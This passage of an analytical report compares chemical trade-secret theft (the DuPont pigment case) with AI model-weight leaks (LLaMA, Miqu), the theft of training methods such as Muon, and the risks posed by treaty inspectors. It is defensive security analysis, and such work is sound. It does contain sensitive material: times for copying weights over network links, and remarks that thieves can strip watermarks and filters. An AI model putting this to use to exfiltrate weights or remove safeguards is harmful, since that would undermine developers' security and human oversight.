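One reason to expect a plant's *technical* secrets to tend toward the kind that is harder for a thief to use is that competitors can buy a finished chemical and analyse it. A secret that shows in the product is therefore difficult to keep, and a company has more reason to patent it. The sequence of temperatures that made the product cheaply leaves fewer traces. OTA also noted that small improvements to a known process may not qualify for a patent. Secrecy is thus often the only protection for the knowledge that a thief finds hardest to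 use. This is little reassurance to a specialty producer whose entire business depends on one unpatented recipe.

### How the theft came out, and what courts could reach

Nearly thirteen years after the first contract, DuPont told the FBI that someone had misappropriated its titanium dioxide secrets. The theft was therefore easy to miss, even though it involved several companies, millions of dollars in bank transfers and a very large construction site. The Justice Department did not say in its announcement what had alerted DuPont. The company also sued Liew, who falsely denied in his answer that his designs used information from Kuan Yin.

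A judge sentenced Liew to 15 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $27.8 million and pay $511,667 in restitution, according to Orrick's *Federal District Court in San Francisco Sentences More Defendants in Trade Secret* (2014). His lawyer had asked for less, arguing that the secrets were not very valuable to DuPont, the Taipei Times (2014) reported. Maegerle got two and a half years and was ordered to pay nearly $750,000, according to Law360's *USA v. Liew et al*. Liew's wife, Christina, pleaded guilty to conspiring to tamper with evidence and received probation. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit upheld the espionage and trade-secret convictions. It threw out two of Liew's other convictions, for conspiracy to obstruct justice and witness tampering, and sent the case back for resentencing and a review of the FBI's notes on Spitler, who had died before he could plead guilty.

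Prosecutors had much less success with the alleged buyer. They charged Pangang and three subsidiaries in 2012. The companies spent years disputing whether they had been validly served with a summons, then claimed the immunity of a foreign state. The Ninth Circuit rejected that claim in 2021 and 2025. The trial opened on 7 July 2026. Six days later the government dropped the charges with prejudice, so it cannot bring them again. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* notes that prosecutors gave no reason, and points to the difficulty of proving cross-border conduct from decades ago. Pangang's lawyers at Quinn Emanuel (2026) credit their own cross-examination of the government's witnesses.

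Imprisoning someone in California does not remove the know-how that an engineer in Chongqing already has. But the owner of a stolen chemical process also has options outside the criminal courts, because using the process requires a factory, which stays in one place and whose products have to be sold. DuPont could sue, although OTA warned that a company seeking damages must prove that the information was stolen and not independently discovered. US trade law lets the International Trade Commission, a federal agency, exclude imports made with stolen trade secrets, even if the theft took place abroad. The US Trade Representative can also retaliate against countries that do not protect intellectual property, though OTA thought this might not work.

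Any import ban depends on knowing who made the goods, and governments often know this for bulk chemicals. Australia is investigating whether Chinese producers have been selling titanium dioxide there at unfairly low prices. Tronox's *Titanium dioxide exported from the People's Republic of China* (2026), a submission from the only Australian manufacturer, lists the exporters that answered the investigators' questionnaire, including a Pangang company in Chongqing. The inquiry concerns prices, not the DuPont theft, and the company's name does not reveal which process it uses. But a government that wanted to shut out pigment made by a stolen process could start from similar records of individual exporters.

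Someone trying to profit from a stolen process may also have to publish it. US prosecutors said Pangang was applying for patents on chloride production using DuPont's secrets, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Firm Faces U.S. Trial Over Stolen Secrets It Can't See* (2019). A patent application gives the victim something to compare with its own files. It could also destroy the secret, since publication ends trade-secret protection for everyone.

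### A secret that outlasted its engineers

Maegerle left DuPont in 1991, so his knowledge from the job was at least 18 years old when Pangang signed the Chongqing contract. The chloride process was about 60 years old. The knowledge still sold for $17.8 million. This long shelf life made the scheme possible, because a buyer who needs fifteen years to turn stolen papers into a working plant will bother only if the process is still worth having when the plant is finished. AI models become obsolete much faster. If chloride technology had moved at that pace, Liew's manual would have been out of date before construction began.

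## The LLaMA and Miqu leaks: what happens when a whole model is copied

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced its LLaMA language models and offered the weights to approved researchers. A week later anyone could download them, and eight days after that a programmer was running one of the models on his laptop. By comparison, Walter Liew's largest customer broke ground on its pigment plant twelve years after his first contract to sell DuPont's process.

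### Meta's LLaMA

LLaMA consisted of four models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta published the software for running them but restricted access to the weights. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply through an online form, and Meta decided case by case. Those it approved could download the weights and keep them on their own computers, under a licence that ruled out commercial use.

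On Friday 3 March someone posted a torrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Everyone who downloads a file by torrent also sends pieces of it to others. No central server holds the file, so the owner cannot stop the sharing by having one shut down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that the link spread quickly and that someone had filed a request on Meta's code page asking the company to add it there. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

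Meta did not deny the leak. It conceded that some people had tried to get round the approval process, defended its policy of sharing models with researchers, and began sending takedown requests. On 20 March Meta (2023) asked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove a project called llama-dl that helped people download the weights. GitHub removed the project and the copies other users had made of it, 403 repositories in all. Meta based its request on copyright, although it was unclear whether copyright covers numbers that a training program produced. Either way, GitHub could not remove the torrent or the copies already on people's own disks.

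Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaked files still contained a code meant for tracing leaks to the person responsible. Meta may therefore have been able to identify the leaker, but the torrent stayed up.

Outsiders soon made the models easier to run. Meta's files used 16 bits for each weight. Georgi Gerganov, a programmer, wrote llama.cpp, a free program that could run the models after rounding each weight to 4 bits (quantisation). Rounding reduces accuracy somewhat but shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size. On 11 March Willison (2023), a programmer and blogger, reported that the smallest model now took up 4 GB and ran on his MacBook. In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, Willison recorded that someone got it running that weekend on a Raspberry Pi, a bare circuit-board computer that costs less than $100, at ten seconds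 per token (a word or part of one). A Pixel 6 phone took 26 seconds per token on Monday, and by Tuesday an older phone took one second per token.

On that Monday a team at Stanford University also released Alpaca. The LLaMA models could continue a piece of text, but Meta had not trained them to follow instructions. The Stanford team trained the smallest one further on 52,000 worked examples. In the announcement quoted by Willison (2023), they said the result could be reproduced for under $600. Most of that paid for an OpenAI model to write the examples, which Futurism reported cost less than $500, with less than $100 for the rest. The researchers considered Alpaca's performance very similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They withdrew their public demonstration on 21 March, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters, but The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make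 a new ChatGPT* (2023) noted that the source code stayed online.

Not all of this work depended on the leak. University researchers could have obtained the weights through Meta's form, and some hobbyists may have too. But Alpaca is good evidence that a competent group has to spend little once it has the weights, however it got them.

Three months later Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have expected the weights to spread, given how little it had done to protect them. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own machines instead of giving them the file. The drafters of an AI treaty would have to make much the same choice about inspectors.

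The LLaMA leak did not seem to hurt Meta badly. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research, and in July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, which most companies could download and use commercially for free. A developer that earns money by charging for access to a secret model would have much more to lose from a leak.

### Mistral's Miqu

In late January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to The Decoder, an anonymous user posted a link on 4chan the same day. Enthusiasts drew attention to the model with quick tests in which it matched or beat the best model that Mistral, a French developer, had released openly. In some tests it also beat Mistral Medium, a stronger model that the company had not released openly.

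Mistral had a habit of putting new models online with little explanation, and VentureBeat reported speculation that the company had leaked this one deliberately. Within days its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model that Mistral had quantised and watermarked. Mistral had trained the model from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

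The leaker therefore had only a reduced-precision copy of Mistral's older work, not its best. Users could still run the model straight away because it had the same structure as Llama 2, which free software already supported. Hobbyists converted the files into a format they could train further, although this could not restore the precision lost in rounding. They then blended the result with other models. One blend, Midnight Miqu, became popular for writing fiction.

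Mensch commented on the page that hosted the files, suggesting that whoever had posted them might credit Mistral. Asking for the files to be removed would have achieved little by then.

A developer can watermark a model by giving each recipient a slightly different copy, so that a leaked file can be traced to whoever received it. A chemical company can't mark the know-how that an inspector remembers. But a watermark is useful only if the owner can examine the stolen copy or its output, and a thief may be able to remove it. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), people with the weights can strip or circumvent built-in labelling mechanisms by retraining the model or editing its weights.

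### No confirmed theft of a frontier model

LLaMA and Miqu both leaked after their developers had given the files to outsiders. Nobody is known to have broken into Meta or Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no leading developer appears to have confirmed one in 2026 either.

The closest recent case involves Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers and had two breaches in October 2026. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported that the first affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited set of accounts ("secrets" here are passwords or digital keys). The second attacker got in through an outside cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' machines. *AI company Fireworks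 says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) instead linked the loss of datasets and other AI-related data to this second breach. Neither account describes the theft of a leading developer's finished model.

American developers have complained more about distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers and trains its own model on them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, described their worry that foreign competitors use it to build cheaper alternatives. The weights never leave the developer's servers. The rival gets only an imitation of the model, but it may be good enough to make stealing the weights less attractive.

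The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because a developer might not notice one. Copying leaves the original untouched, and the developer's own machines read the weights every time they load the model, so an extra read may not look suspicious.

The public learned about the LLaMA and Miqu leaks because the leakers posted the models on well-known websites. A company or government that wanted an advantage over its rivals would have kept its copy secret. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often models are copied, and they probably under-represent the thieves a developer would worry about most.

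Weights are easier to protect than process secrets in one respect, because they can leave a building only through a cable, a radio link or a physical device, and the owner can monitor all of these. Network records may show an unusually large transfer, if somebody checks them and the thief has not tampered with them. There is no similar record of what a visiting engineer noticed about a reactor.

### How long copying takes

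The size of a weights file is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bits used for each, divided by eight to convert to bytes. The time needed to send it is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection. For a trillion weights at 4 bits each:

1,000,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 500 billion bytes, or 500 GB

4,000 billion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 400 seconds

A 10-gigabit link, which is ordinary equipment in a data centre, could therefore carry the whole model in just under seven minutes.

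| Model | Weights | Bits per weight | File size | Time over a 10-gigabit link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, smallest version, quantised | 7 billion | 4 | 3.5 GB | 3 seconds |
| Miqu, if quantised to 4 bits | 70 billion | 4 | 35 GB | 28 seconds |
| LLaMA, all four versions as Meta distributed them | 118 billion | 16 | 236 GB | About 3 minutes |
| Hypothetical large model, quantised | 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | Just under 7 minutes |
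| The same model before quantisation | 1 trillion | 16 | 2,000 GB | About 27 minutes |

Real files are somewhat larger than this, because quantised formats also store scaling factors and often keep some weights at higher precision. Willison's copy of the smallest LLaMA was 4 GB instead of 3.5 GB. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, stores most of its weights at 4 bits and takes up roughly 594 GB. Copying it over the same link would take about eight minutes.

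Leading American developers do not publish the sizes of their best models, so a trillion weights is only an illustration. The conclusion would hold even if that figure were far off. A model ten times bigger would take a little over an hour to send at 4 bits per weight, and would still fit on a portable drive. Real connections are slower than their rated speed, and a developer can limit how much data leaves its protected machines. On a home connection sending 100 megabits a second, the 500 GB file would take about eleven hours.

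A single undetected copy therefore exposes everything in the file, but an interrupted copy may be worth far less, because a model needs nearly all its layers to work. In chemical espionage, by contrast, the Monsanto engineer at Luling could have stopped after one day and still left with something useful.

No one can memorize the weights of even the smallest LLaMA, so if Meta had let researchers use the models only on its own computers, they could have taken away only the models' answers.

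### What the thief has to add

Running a model quickly requires enough fast memory for its weights, plus some for the text it is processing. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 GB, which is enough to run Kimi K2 Thinking for many users at once. Such servers cost roughly $300,000 to $400,000 in 2025, and cloud companies rented them by the hour. A single user could run the same model at a comfortable reading speed on two Apple desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each, which cost about $20,000 for the pair in 2025. Serving millions of customers would take many more machines, but someone who wants a model for private use does not need them.

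The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and adapt, so the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced groups. These requirements give some protection against casual downloaders, but much less against a government or company that could steal from a leading developer or place an agent on an inspection team. A few hundred thousand dollars would be a minor expense for them, and far less than a chemical plant costs.

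The thief also needs software to run the model. A large model consists of many layers, each with several blocks of weights, and the software has to combine them in the right order. It also needs the tokeniser, a small file used to convert text into the numbered pieces the model was trained on. This was easy for LLaMA and Miqu, because Meta had published the code for LLaMA, and Miqu had the same structure as a model that thousands of people already used.

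A secret model might have an unusual structure, and the thief might get the weights without the software. Weights files usually label each block and give its dimensions, which would help a skilled engineer work out the rest. Some details could still be missing, and one mistake can turn the output into gibberish. Neither leak shows how long it would take to get such a model working. But the engineer could test a guess in minutes by running the model and reading the output, whereas Liew's customers would have had to build what a drawing showed to find out whether they had misread it.

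Changing a model takes more skill than running one. CyberScoop judged that training LLaMA for a new purpose would take a fair amount of technical skill, but that using it to write spam or disinformation would be easy. A university team released Alpaca, a retrained version of LLaMA, the following week, which suggests that retraining was already not very difficult for such a team. Free software has made it easier since then.

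### What a weights file lacks

RAND, an American research organisation, says that weights encode a model's core capabilities. Someone who steals them can reproduce those capabilities without repeating the research, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars, none of which the thief has to pay.

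Someone who steals weights also avoids the problem of tacit knowledge that Polanyi saw with the light-bulb machine. The weights already contain whatever the model learned in training, including things its developers could not explain, and the model works for whoever runs it.

The weights file does not contain the training data, although a model can sometimes repeat passages of it. It also lacks the training code, the records of failed experiments, and the reasons why the developer chose one method over another. A thief who wanted to build a better model from scratch would still have to learn how. A developer's product often includes components outside the weights, such as search tools, instructions to the model, and separate filters for dangerous requests. The thief may have to replace some of these, but will want to do without others, such as the filters.

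So a weights file is a complete copy of one model but contains only part of the developer's ability to make others. This only partly limits the damage, because weights are also a useful starting point for new models. Mistral made Miqu by further training Llama 2's weights, which Meta had released openly, and quickly had a model good enough to offer to customers. Mistral already employed expert researchers, and a less capable group might not have managed this. But a competent thief could use stolen weights to shorten its own development, much as DuPont's manual saved Pangang from trying designs that did not work.

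### Why the owner cannot get a public copy back

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it, block a user or switch it off, but it loses those powers over a copy on someone else's computer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the inability to withdraw access or monitor use among the distinctive properties of models with public weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the spread of the risks irreversible and adds that safeguards are relatively easy to remove. These works mostly concern models that developers release on purpose, but the same problems apply to leaked weights.

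The owner of a stolen model might, in principle, recover it while only one person has it. Police could seize the thief's drives, and a court could order the thief to delete the file, although nobody could be sure that there were no other copies. After publication, the owner would have to find everyone who had downloaded it. The 403 repositories that GitHub removed were a small part of LLaMA's distribution, and they were easier to remove than the rest because a single American company controlled them all.

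A published chemical formula cannot be recalled either, but its owner can more easily act against people who use it. DuPont knew where Pangang's factory was, and a government can stop pigment at a port. A stolen model can run on rented computers in almost any country, and its answers need not contain anything that identifies their source. If the thief uses the model only internally, there may be no product to block and no competitor to sue.

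The owner's main consolation is that its next model may soon make the stolen one less valuable. Mensch was already calling Miqu old in January 2024, about four months after Mistral had finished the model's main training. LLaMA's weights stayed restricted for a week, and less than five months after announcing them Meta was giving away a better model. By November 2026 Willison was running Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop. This Chinese model has about four times as many weights as the LLaMA he had tried in 2023.

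## AI training methods: the secrets that do resemble chemical know-how

Someone who steals a model's weights gets that model, but not the developer's knowledge of how to train the next one. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls this knowledge "algorithmic insights" and concludes that it is harder to secure than weights. An inspector can overhear an insight or read it off a screen, and remember it after leaving.

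### What counts as an insight, and how it gets out

The RAND definition covers new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve an AI system. Some concern training, such as model design or a better way to clean data. Others improve a model after its main training or make it cheaper to run. The definition excludes the weights themselves, raw data and anything already public.

The team consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. The experts judged which methods of theft would be feasible for five classes of attacker, from an amateur with $1,000 to a leading state spending up to $1 billion.

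The resulting catalogue has 44 "attack vectors", or ways of obtaining a secret. RAND had already listed 38 of them in its 2024 report on model weights. The six new ones are former employees, elicitation (drawing a secret out of someone in friendly conversation), looking over a person's shoulder, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and tampering with training data so that a model later leaks information. Treaty inspectors are not on the list, but they would be well placed to use several of these methods.

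Only one of the 20 experts specialised in AI research, while three specialised in espionage through people, so the panel was better qualified to judge how secrets get out than which ones matter. Its ratings are also opinions, not counts of real thefts, and six extra vectors would be weak evidence on their own. The stronger argument is that many of the shared vectors reveal more when the target is an insight. A hidden microphone might help someone planning to steal weights, but it can pick up a complete insight in one meeting.

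Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect how easily an insight leaks. All four have counterparts in a chemical plant:

| Property | When an insight leaks easily | Chemical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Size and complexity | Someone can explain it in a few sentences | A reactor temperature, as opposed to a 407-page manual |
| Access | Many staff need it for their work | Settings that everyone on a shift knows |
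| Medium and location | It is in code, slides, messages and people's heads | Gauges, logbooks and operators' habits |
| Observability | Outsiders can infer it from how the model behaves | A formula that rivals can find by analysing the product |

Model weights are too large for anyone to pass on by describing them, few people need a copy, and a developer can keep them on a small number of servers. Researchers can't restrict access to training methods in the same way, because they have to write them into code and discuss them with colleagues.

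Even the most valuable insights can be small enough to leak easily. The RAND team gives the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Attention lets a model weigh every earlier word when it predicts the next. Google researchers published it in 2017, but workshop participants thought that if the researchers had kept it secret, it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

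### A training trick small enough to memorise

An optimiser is the rule for adjusting a model's weights during training, and for years the standard one was AdamW. In 2024 Jordan and colleagues published an alternative called Muon. If a company had kept Muon secret, an inspector could have memorised it and left with the secret.

Most of a model's weights sit in rectangular grids, or matrices. For each matrix, Muon keeps a running average, M, of the adjustments that recent training text calls for. A few patterns of change usually dominate M, while weaker ones that may also be useful barely register. Muon makes them all about equally strong. In algebra, M can be split into patterns (U and V) and their strengths (S):

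M = U S Vᵀ

Muon replaces this with U Vᵀ, which keeps the patterns and drops the differences in strength. It then rescales the result to a sensible step size.

Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon uses a shortcut. It shrinks M until no strength exceeds 1, then applies a short formula to the matrix several times. Each round changes every strength s as follows:

s → 3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵

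A pattern with a strength of 0.1 rises to 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two. Further rounds leave it between roughly 0.7 and 1.2, close enough to 1 for training. PyTorch, a free toolkit for building AI models, includes the formula's three numbers as default settings. An engineer who already knew the field could memorise them in a minute and probably work out suitable numbers from the idea alone.

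Estimates of Muon's advantage vary widely. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Muon reaches the same level of error as AdamW in about half as many steps, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) also cites a twofold gain in efficiency. The experiments in *NorMuon* (2025) suggest a much smaller gain. On a model with 1.1 billion weights, a refined version of Muon was about 22% more efficient than Adam, a close relative of AdamW, and 11% more efficient than Muon, which implies that Muon itself was only about 10% more efficient than Adam. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) adds that Muon is typically fast only early in training. Still, cutting even a tenth from the cost of a very large training run would be worthwhile.

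*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used Muon to train a model with 1.6 trillion weights on 33 trillion tokens of text. At 4 bits per weight, the model's file would take up 800 GB, while a description of Muon fits on an index card.

The card doesn't explain how to divide the work among thousands of chips. This is easy with AdamW, which can treat each weight separately, but Muon needs a whole matrix at once, so DeepSeek had to devise its own method. An outsider who had learned only the formula would have to solve that problem again, much as Liew's customers had to adapt DuPont's drawings to a bigger plant.

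Other training secrets are far too long to memorise, since a complete training system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. The RAND team's example of the risk from former employees is a man whom US prosecutors accused in 2025 of uploading proprietary technical files from a large technology company. If the accusation is right, he did not rely on memory. AI methods therefore range, like chemical secrets, from a single setting to something more like the Kuan Yin manual.

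### What an inspector could work out from permitted figures

An inspector might learn a training secret without seeing any code. Suppose a treaty limits the computing power used in a training run. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. DeepSeek's largest V4 model uses only 49 billion of its weights for any one token, so the estimate is:

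6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ calculations

Anyone who knows two of the three quantities can calculate the third. If a host declared the total and the number of weights in use, the inspector could work out how much text the developer had trained on.

DeepSeek published these figures, but another company might want to hide them, because finding a better balance between model size and the amount of training text has been valuable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes a 3.7-fold gain in efficiency to the shift towards more text that followed a 2022 study known as Chinchilla. The inspector's calculation resembles estimating a chemical plant's yield from its deliveries and shipments.

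The host could withhold the model's size and let inspectors check the declared total against the number of chips and how long they ran. This would protect the ratio but not the size of the run.

### A notebook or a connected device

Weights are much safer than training methods from an inspector who can only look and take notes. Allowing a camera barely changes this. One photo of a whiteboard could be enough to reveal a training trick, but if a screen showed 5,000 weights at a time, photographing all 1.6 trillion at one picture a second would take about ten years.

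Looking can be an effective way to steal sensitive information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, at 46 companies in eight countries. Testers who tried to collect such information by sight succeeded in 91% of attempts, and 49% of attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiment's sponsor, 3M, sells privacy screens. An escorted inspector would have a harder time in a building that had prepared for the visit, but the precautions would have to work in every room the inspector entered.

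A chemical company can tape over a gauge, but conversation is harder to control because inspectors have to ask questions. Elicitation normally works because the target does not realise that someone wants information. Researchers know that an inspector does, but they may not know which details the inspector needs and which would help a competitor. AI researchers are also used to discussing their work openly, and may reveal too much before the developer can stop them.

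Weights become more exposed than training secrets if an inspector can connect a device to the servers that hold the weights. Over a 10-gigabit link, the inspector could copy all 800 GB of DeepSeek's weights in about 11 minutes. The same device would collect only the training secrets stored on those machines, and the developer might not have written down the reasons for its choices anywhere.

The risk depends on which machine the device can reach. A researcher's laptop may hold code, notes and messages but no weights, so a device plugged into it would threaten the methods more. RAND's conclusion that insights are harder to secure covers all these routes, including phishing emails and bribed staff, so insights may not be the bigger worry during an inspection in which visitors bring their own equipment into the server room.

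To protect its methods, a host has to limit what its own staff know and say. The RAND report's main remedy is to divide the work into compartments, so that each researcher learns only what the job requires. At the strictest of the report's five security levels, staff could not work remotely on the most sensitive methods, and some might live on site. An inspector checking a whole training run might need access to several compartments, and could come to understand the methods more completely than most employees do.

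### What the thief still needs

A stolen training method may help a thief build several better models, although it is not itself a working model, as stolen weights are. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce the kinds of answers people prefer. A rival that had learned the technique before its publication could have used it to improve every language model it trained afterwards.

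To benefit, the rival would have needed computing power, data and skilled engineers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* shows that the gain from better methods can depend heavily on scale. For small models, all the innovations it tested together made training about 8 times more efficient than with an older design. At the computing budgets of 2023, the estimated gain was about 3,360 times, mostly from the transformer. The larger figure is uncertain because it is projected from small experiments, far beyond their range. Still, a thief limited to small training runs may gain little from a method that makes large runs much more efficient.

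DeepSeek's training methods were valuable to it partly because it already had the equipment and staff to use them. The company is often cited as proof that clever methods can make up for a shortage of chips, because its V3 model competed with leading American ones after a final training run that cost a reported $5.6 million. That figure excluded earlier research, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

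A stolen method could therefore be worth a great deal to a rival developer but nearly useless to a small criminal group, unless the group sold it. Chemical know-how is similar, but the buyer of a pigment process has to build a new plant to use it, while a developer can try a new optimiser in its next training run on the chips it already owns.

The owner of a training method might never find out that it had leaked. A conversation usually leaves no record, although copying a code repository may. If a competitor later used the same method, it could plausibly say that its own researchers had found it, and sometimes that would be true. The competitor might also train its models in private, leaving the original developer with nothing to compare.

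The RAND list includes one partial answer, the canary trap, in which a company gives different people slightly different false details and waits to see which version turns up elsewhere. This could work even if the thief had memorised the detail. But a host that gave inspectors false information would undermine the inspection, and might give them good reason to suspect that it was hiding a violation.

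Training methods vary more than models in how long they stay valuable. Some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks, because rivals find them independently or move on to something better. Others stay useful for years. DeepSeek's 2026 model still uses the transformer design from 2017, though the design gave it no advantage by then because everyone else used it too.

### When inspectors leave for the industry

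The OPCW recruits inspectors who can understand what they see in a plant. In *Inspector (P-3)*, a job advertisement that closed in February 2026, it asked candidates for chemical production technologist to have at least five years' experience in areas such as process operations or plant design. The advertised pay was about $105,000 a year, and professional staff can normally serve for no more than seven years.

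Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect an AI inspectorate to have more trouble keeping its staff than nuclear and chemical inspectorates do. They estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who moved to a developer could therefore earn about four to nearly forty times as much. Not every inspector would qualify for such a job, but those who best understood what they had inspected would be the most likely to get one.

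The researchers also say that the seven-year limit already causes a brain drain at the OPCW. OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024) supports them on the loss of experience, reporting that 35 inspectors, including 21 team leaders, reached the end of their regular tenure in 2023. That is about a third of the inspectorate, if it has roughly 100 members as Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate. Neither source gives figures on where inspectors go next, so these numbers are not evidence that inspectors take companies' secrets to competitors.

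The limit also has exceptions. Former inspectors can return for up to three years and may fill up to 20% of inspector posts. The OPCW (2023) allowed up to ten staff at a time to stay up to three years beyond the limit. The OPCW (2025) allowed some former staff to return for a second seven-year term, normally after a break of at least three years, with no more than 20 such posts filled at once. The decision doesn't restrict where they work during the break. Under the same rule, an AI inspector could leave to work for a developer and later return to inspect that developer's rivals.

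An honest former inspector could still pass on a secret by accident. The OPCW's secrecy agreement binds inspectors for five years after they leave, but people cannot choose to forget that a promising method failed at another company. If a new colleague suggests trying that method, the former inspector might advise against it without quite remembering why. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that former employees may not realise that what they know is proprietary. Inspectors could find it even harder to tell, because they would have seen the work of several competing companies.

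Employees already carry knowledge of training methods from one developer to another when they change jobs. Many leading American developers are in California, where courts generally refuse to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor, so an inspector may add little to what these companies already learn from each other. But far fewer people move between leading American and Chinese laboratories, and an international inspectorate could put citizens of each country inside the other country's laboratories. Governments would probably worry more about methods passing between the two countries than between California companies.

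A treaty could reduce the risk by assigning each inspector to a single developer, but inspectors who had seen only one company would find it harder to recognise anything unusual. The inspectorate could also hire people with less expertise, who would learn less that they could use elsewhere, though they might also miss more during inspections. Higher pay and permanent posts would keep experienced inspectors from leaving, but governments have not had to pay for these in chemical inspections.

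Another option is a waiting period before a former inspector can join a developer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest something similar for staff who move between a company's most sensitive compartments. A waiting period might work better for AI than for chemicals, because many training tricks would probably be outdated within two years. But based on the pay Andersson Sundén and colleagues report, two years out of the industry would cost a senior engineer at least $1 million, and few would accept that unless the inspectorate made up the difference.

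## What a single breach costs: the cases compared

Chemical secrets and AI secrets come out differently on the five questions that separate how likely a breach is from how much it costs.

| Question | Trial visit at Luling | DuPont's pigment process | LLaMA and Miqu | AI training methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much can one act expose? | Part of one plant's process | A 407-page manual for one plant | A whole working model | Often a single technique |
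| Can a person remember it? | Much of it | The engineers' judgement, but not the manual | No | Yes, if it is compact |
| What does the thief still need? | The missing details, a plant and staff | A plant, experienced staff and years of work | Software and enough computing power | Chips, data and engineers for a new training run |
| Would the owner notice? | Perhaps not | DuPont went to the FBI after nearly 13 years | Soon, because the leakers published the files | Perhaps never |
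| How long does it stay valuable? | The trial did not test this | At least 18 years | Months | From weeks to years |

Of the secrets compared, model weights are the ones a single breach exposes most fully, and the thief has to add the least to use them. However, they are also the hardest to steal by memorizing. Training methods are closer to the chemical process secrets.

The cases are uneven evidence because only the Luling visit resembled an inspection, and the spy there had permission. The table is therefore a better guide to what a breach exposes than to how often breaches happen.

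### Losses in dollars

The chemical figures come from a 1992 survey that the Office of Technology Assessment reported. Eight of the eleven chemical companies that replied described 21 incidents. Six of these cost a total of $86.25 million, an average of about $14 million each (roughly $34 million at today's prices). The companies gave no figure for the other 15 and did not explain how they calculated the losses from the six. The average may overstate the cost of a typical theft, because companies have more reason to calculate large losses. None of the incidents involved a treaty inspector, because the survey came before the treaty. Current or former employees took part in 37% of the incidents.

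Development costs give a rough ceiling on what a thief could save. OTA estimated that bringing a new drug to market in the 1980s took 12 years and cost $194 million in 1990 dollars, which is nearly $500 million now. Its estimate of $25 million for a new pesticide, taken from a 1983 magazine article, would be around $80 million today. These sums also pay for safety tests and failed candidates, so someone who copies only the production process saves less.

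There are no loss figures for AI, because nobody has confirmed the theft of a leading model. The nearest substitute is the cost of developing a model, most of which is spent on work other than the training run that produces the finished model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs for the models it released. The rest went on experiments at various scales, artificial training data and models that were never released.

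Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took about 23% of MiniMax's research computing and 12% of Z.ai's. By Epoch AI's breakdown, each company also spent between a third and two fifths as much on staff as on research computing in 2025.

According to the same breakdown, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025, out of $9.7 billion in total expenses. It spent another $2.9 billion on staff and everything else except serving customers. These figures come from press reports of the company's own projections. Anthropic released at least six models that year, so dividing the research computing equally among six gives about $680 million per model, although some of them were probably versions of one another.

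Spending has since risen steeply. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put the company's computing and infrastructure bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023. Much of that pays for answering customers' requests, so it is not the price of a model.

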